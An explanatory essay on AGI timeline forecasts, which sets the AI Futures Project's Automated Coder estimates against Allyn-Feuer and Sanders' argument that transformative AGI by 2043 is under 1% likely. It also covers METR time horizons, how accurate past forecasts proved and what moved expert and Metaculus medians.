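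The group's main milestone is now the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project favours a method based on how much AI speeds those engineers up. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up at the milestone:

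months left = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

That gives a date of spring 2028. The date is not very sensitive to today's speed-up. If the speed-up is 1.04-fold, the low end of the range in a METR study, the same formula gives 45 months, or spring 2030. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time, and moves to late 2031 if that is 15 months instead of five. Kokotajlo's five-month figure is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up.

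Two other methods, based on METR's time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, give similar dates. This agreement adds little support because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through one model. Kokotajlo takes some comfort from it, but the group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Automating programming also falls well short of matching human cognition. The group defines AGI more strictly, as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it later. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He lowered these from the model's estimates of 70% and nearly 90%. All these forecasts assume that developers move as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

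### A probability below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean systems deployed at scale by 2043, listed the events that would have to happen first, and multiplied their probabilities.

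| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
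| Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic and depression all fail to derail it | 38% | 0.4% |

The last row combines five separate estimates. The learning step is there because many human skills take years of practice in which each attempt depends on feedback from the last. An AI that had to practise the same way at the same speed would not be ready by 2043.

Much of the pessimism comes from steps unrelated to software. Even if the first three steps were certain, the overall probability would be only 10%. A forecast about cognition alone can leave out the robot step, which raises the probability to 17%.

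Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it hard to adjust enough for those successes. Suppose ten steps each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or hard, with a 30% chance for each. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed 17% of the time. After a few successes, a forecaster should conclude that AI is probably easy and give the remaining steps close to 90%.

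Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made such adjustments. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's. They also argued that AGI would make regulation and war more likely, which is a fair reason for some later numbers to stay low. The 46% for chips and power is harder to defend. They write that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed only about 100,000 silicon wafers, and a system that runs for under $25 an hour is more likely than most to need few. The risk of derailment also depends on the date. If everything else were ready by 2033, a war or a depression would have about half as much time to intervene. Assuming the risks are spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding derailment would rise from 38% to about 61%.

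They answer the objection about alternative routes by saying that their steps are generic and assume no particular algorithm. That answer works for the first step but less well for the second. A company can train a model slowly, once, and then copy it, so an AI that learned no faster than a person might still do much of the world's work. It would fall short in jobs that keep changing.

### What has happened to the cost step

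The 16% for running costs was the lowest probability in the calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude either way, and expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years.

The hardware forecast looks reasonable so far. A 100-fold gain in 15 years is 36% a year, which lies between Byrnes's 30% and the 49% that Epoch AI measured for recent chips. The problem is the brain estimate, whose lower figure of 10^20 FLOP/s is 1,000 times the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. An H100 chip, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, cost about $3 an hour in the nanochat training run. Running enough of them to reach 10^20 FLOP/s would cost about $300,000 an hour.

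The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has also fallen much faster than chips alone can explain. Nobody sells a human equivalent yet, so these prices can't settle the question, but they suggest that cost depends heavily on ability. Each attempt by Claude Fable 5 at a simulated office project cost about $31, and 3% of attempts fully succeeded. A success therefore cost roughly $1,000, as much as 41 hours of work at $25 an hour. At the same price per attempt, a 60% success rate would lower that to about $52. Better software could therefore satisfy both the cost step and the algorithm step, so treating them as separate makes the combined probability too low.

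The 16% estimate now looks much too low. But raising it to 80% brings the total to only 2%, so anyone who rejects the conclusion also has to reject several of the other estimates.

### The best case for the 2040s and the best case for this decade

The case for later dates starts with the cost of compute. *METR Time Horizons*, which mostly argues for early dates, notes that continuing to increase compute at the present rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. If developers haven't reached AGI by then, they may face many years of small efficiency gains. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software progress slows along with compute growth, and AI reaches 80% success on month-long software tasks around 2037, assuming the tasks it can complete 80% of the time stay a quarter as long as those it can complete half the time. AI would presumably take longer to do as well at work that no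 program can check or that nobody has recorded, which pushes the forecast into the 2040s.

The case depends on AI researchers being a poor substitute for compute. The 50% horizon grew rapidly in 2024 and 2025 while compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against a fixed link between the two. Reliability on real research tasks has grown slowly, which supports a late date, though for a different reason.

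In its early scenario, *METR Time Horizons* extends the recent pace through 2027. Models in early 2028 would then have a 50% horizon of about six months, which its writer thinks would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies. Models would then improve even faster, reaching broadly human-level ability in 2028 or 2029. This scenario assumes that software can keep improving faster than compute grows, at least until AI research starts to speed itself up. The writer's best guess is that the pace will slow before then.

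Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives strong support to early dates. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that AI will manage only tasks that would take a person hours or days. But for software to match human cognition before 2030, this progress would have to carry over quickly to work without such checks, and Epoch's tests on its own office work provide limited evidence that it will.

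### How the nearer forecasts turned out

The dates Kurzweil and Moravec gave, 2029 and 2040, have not arrived, but shorter-term forecasts can already be checked, and in recent years AI has often reached milestones earlier than forecast. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, later than they expected machines to do every task. These two forecasts are inconsistent, because solving such a problem is itself a task.

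*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found experts more optimistic about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

In spring 2026, LEAP experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that one of OpenAI's models had already passed eight hours in 2026, though not on real research work.

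Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. The AI Futures Project grades progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and says that China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026 as the scenario described. That pace is still fast, but the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario it is grading.

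A good overall forecasting record doesn't show whose AI dates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters had given only a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by about 2048.

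### What moved the medians

On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. Forecasters there then pushed the median date back two years between early 2025 and February 2026. The researchers' date for when AI could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in the sixteen months to October 2023.

At the long-run rate of about fivefold a year, the compute in the largest training runs grew some 16,000-fold between 2016 and 2022, and algorithms improved throughout, yet researchers hardly changed their median date. They moved it after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when millions of people could see what the models did. The most likely explanation is that researchers were responding to new evidence of what models could do. Spending and better software produced that ability, but neither had moved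 the median much while the results were less visible. When Grace and colleagues asked what had driven the previous decade's progress, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it the most.

Forecasts built on models change more directly with their inputs. Cheaper computing helped bring Cotra's date forward, and faster measured software progress helped bring Crox's forward. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because the group switched to METR's revised time horizons, which were also new evidence about ability, or at least a new way of measuring it.

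Expert opinion has moved less since then. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.2 points on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, and superforecasters' average rose 0.39. Both groups answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and the models released that autumn.
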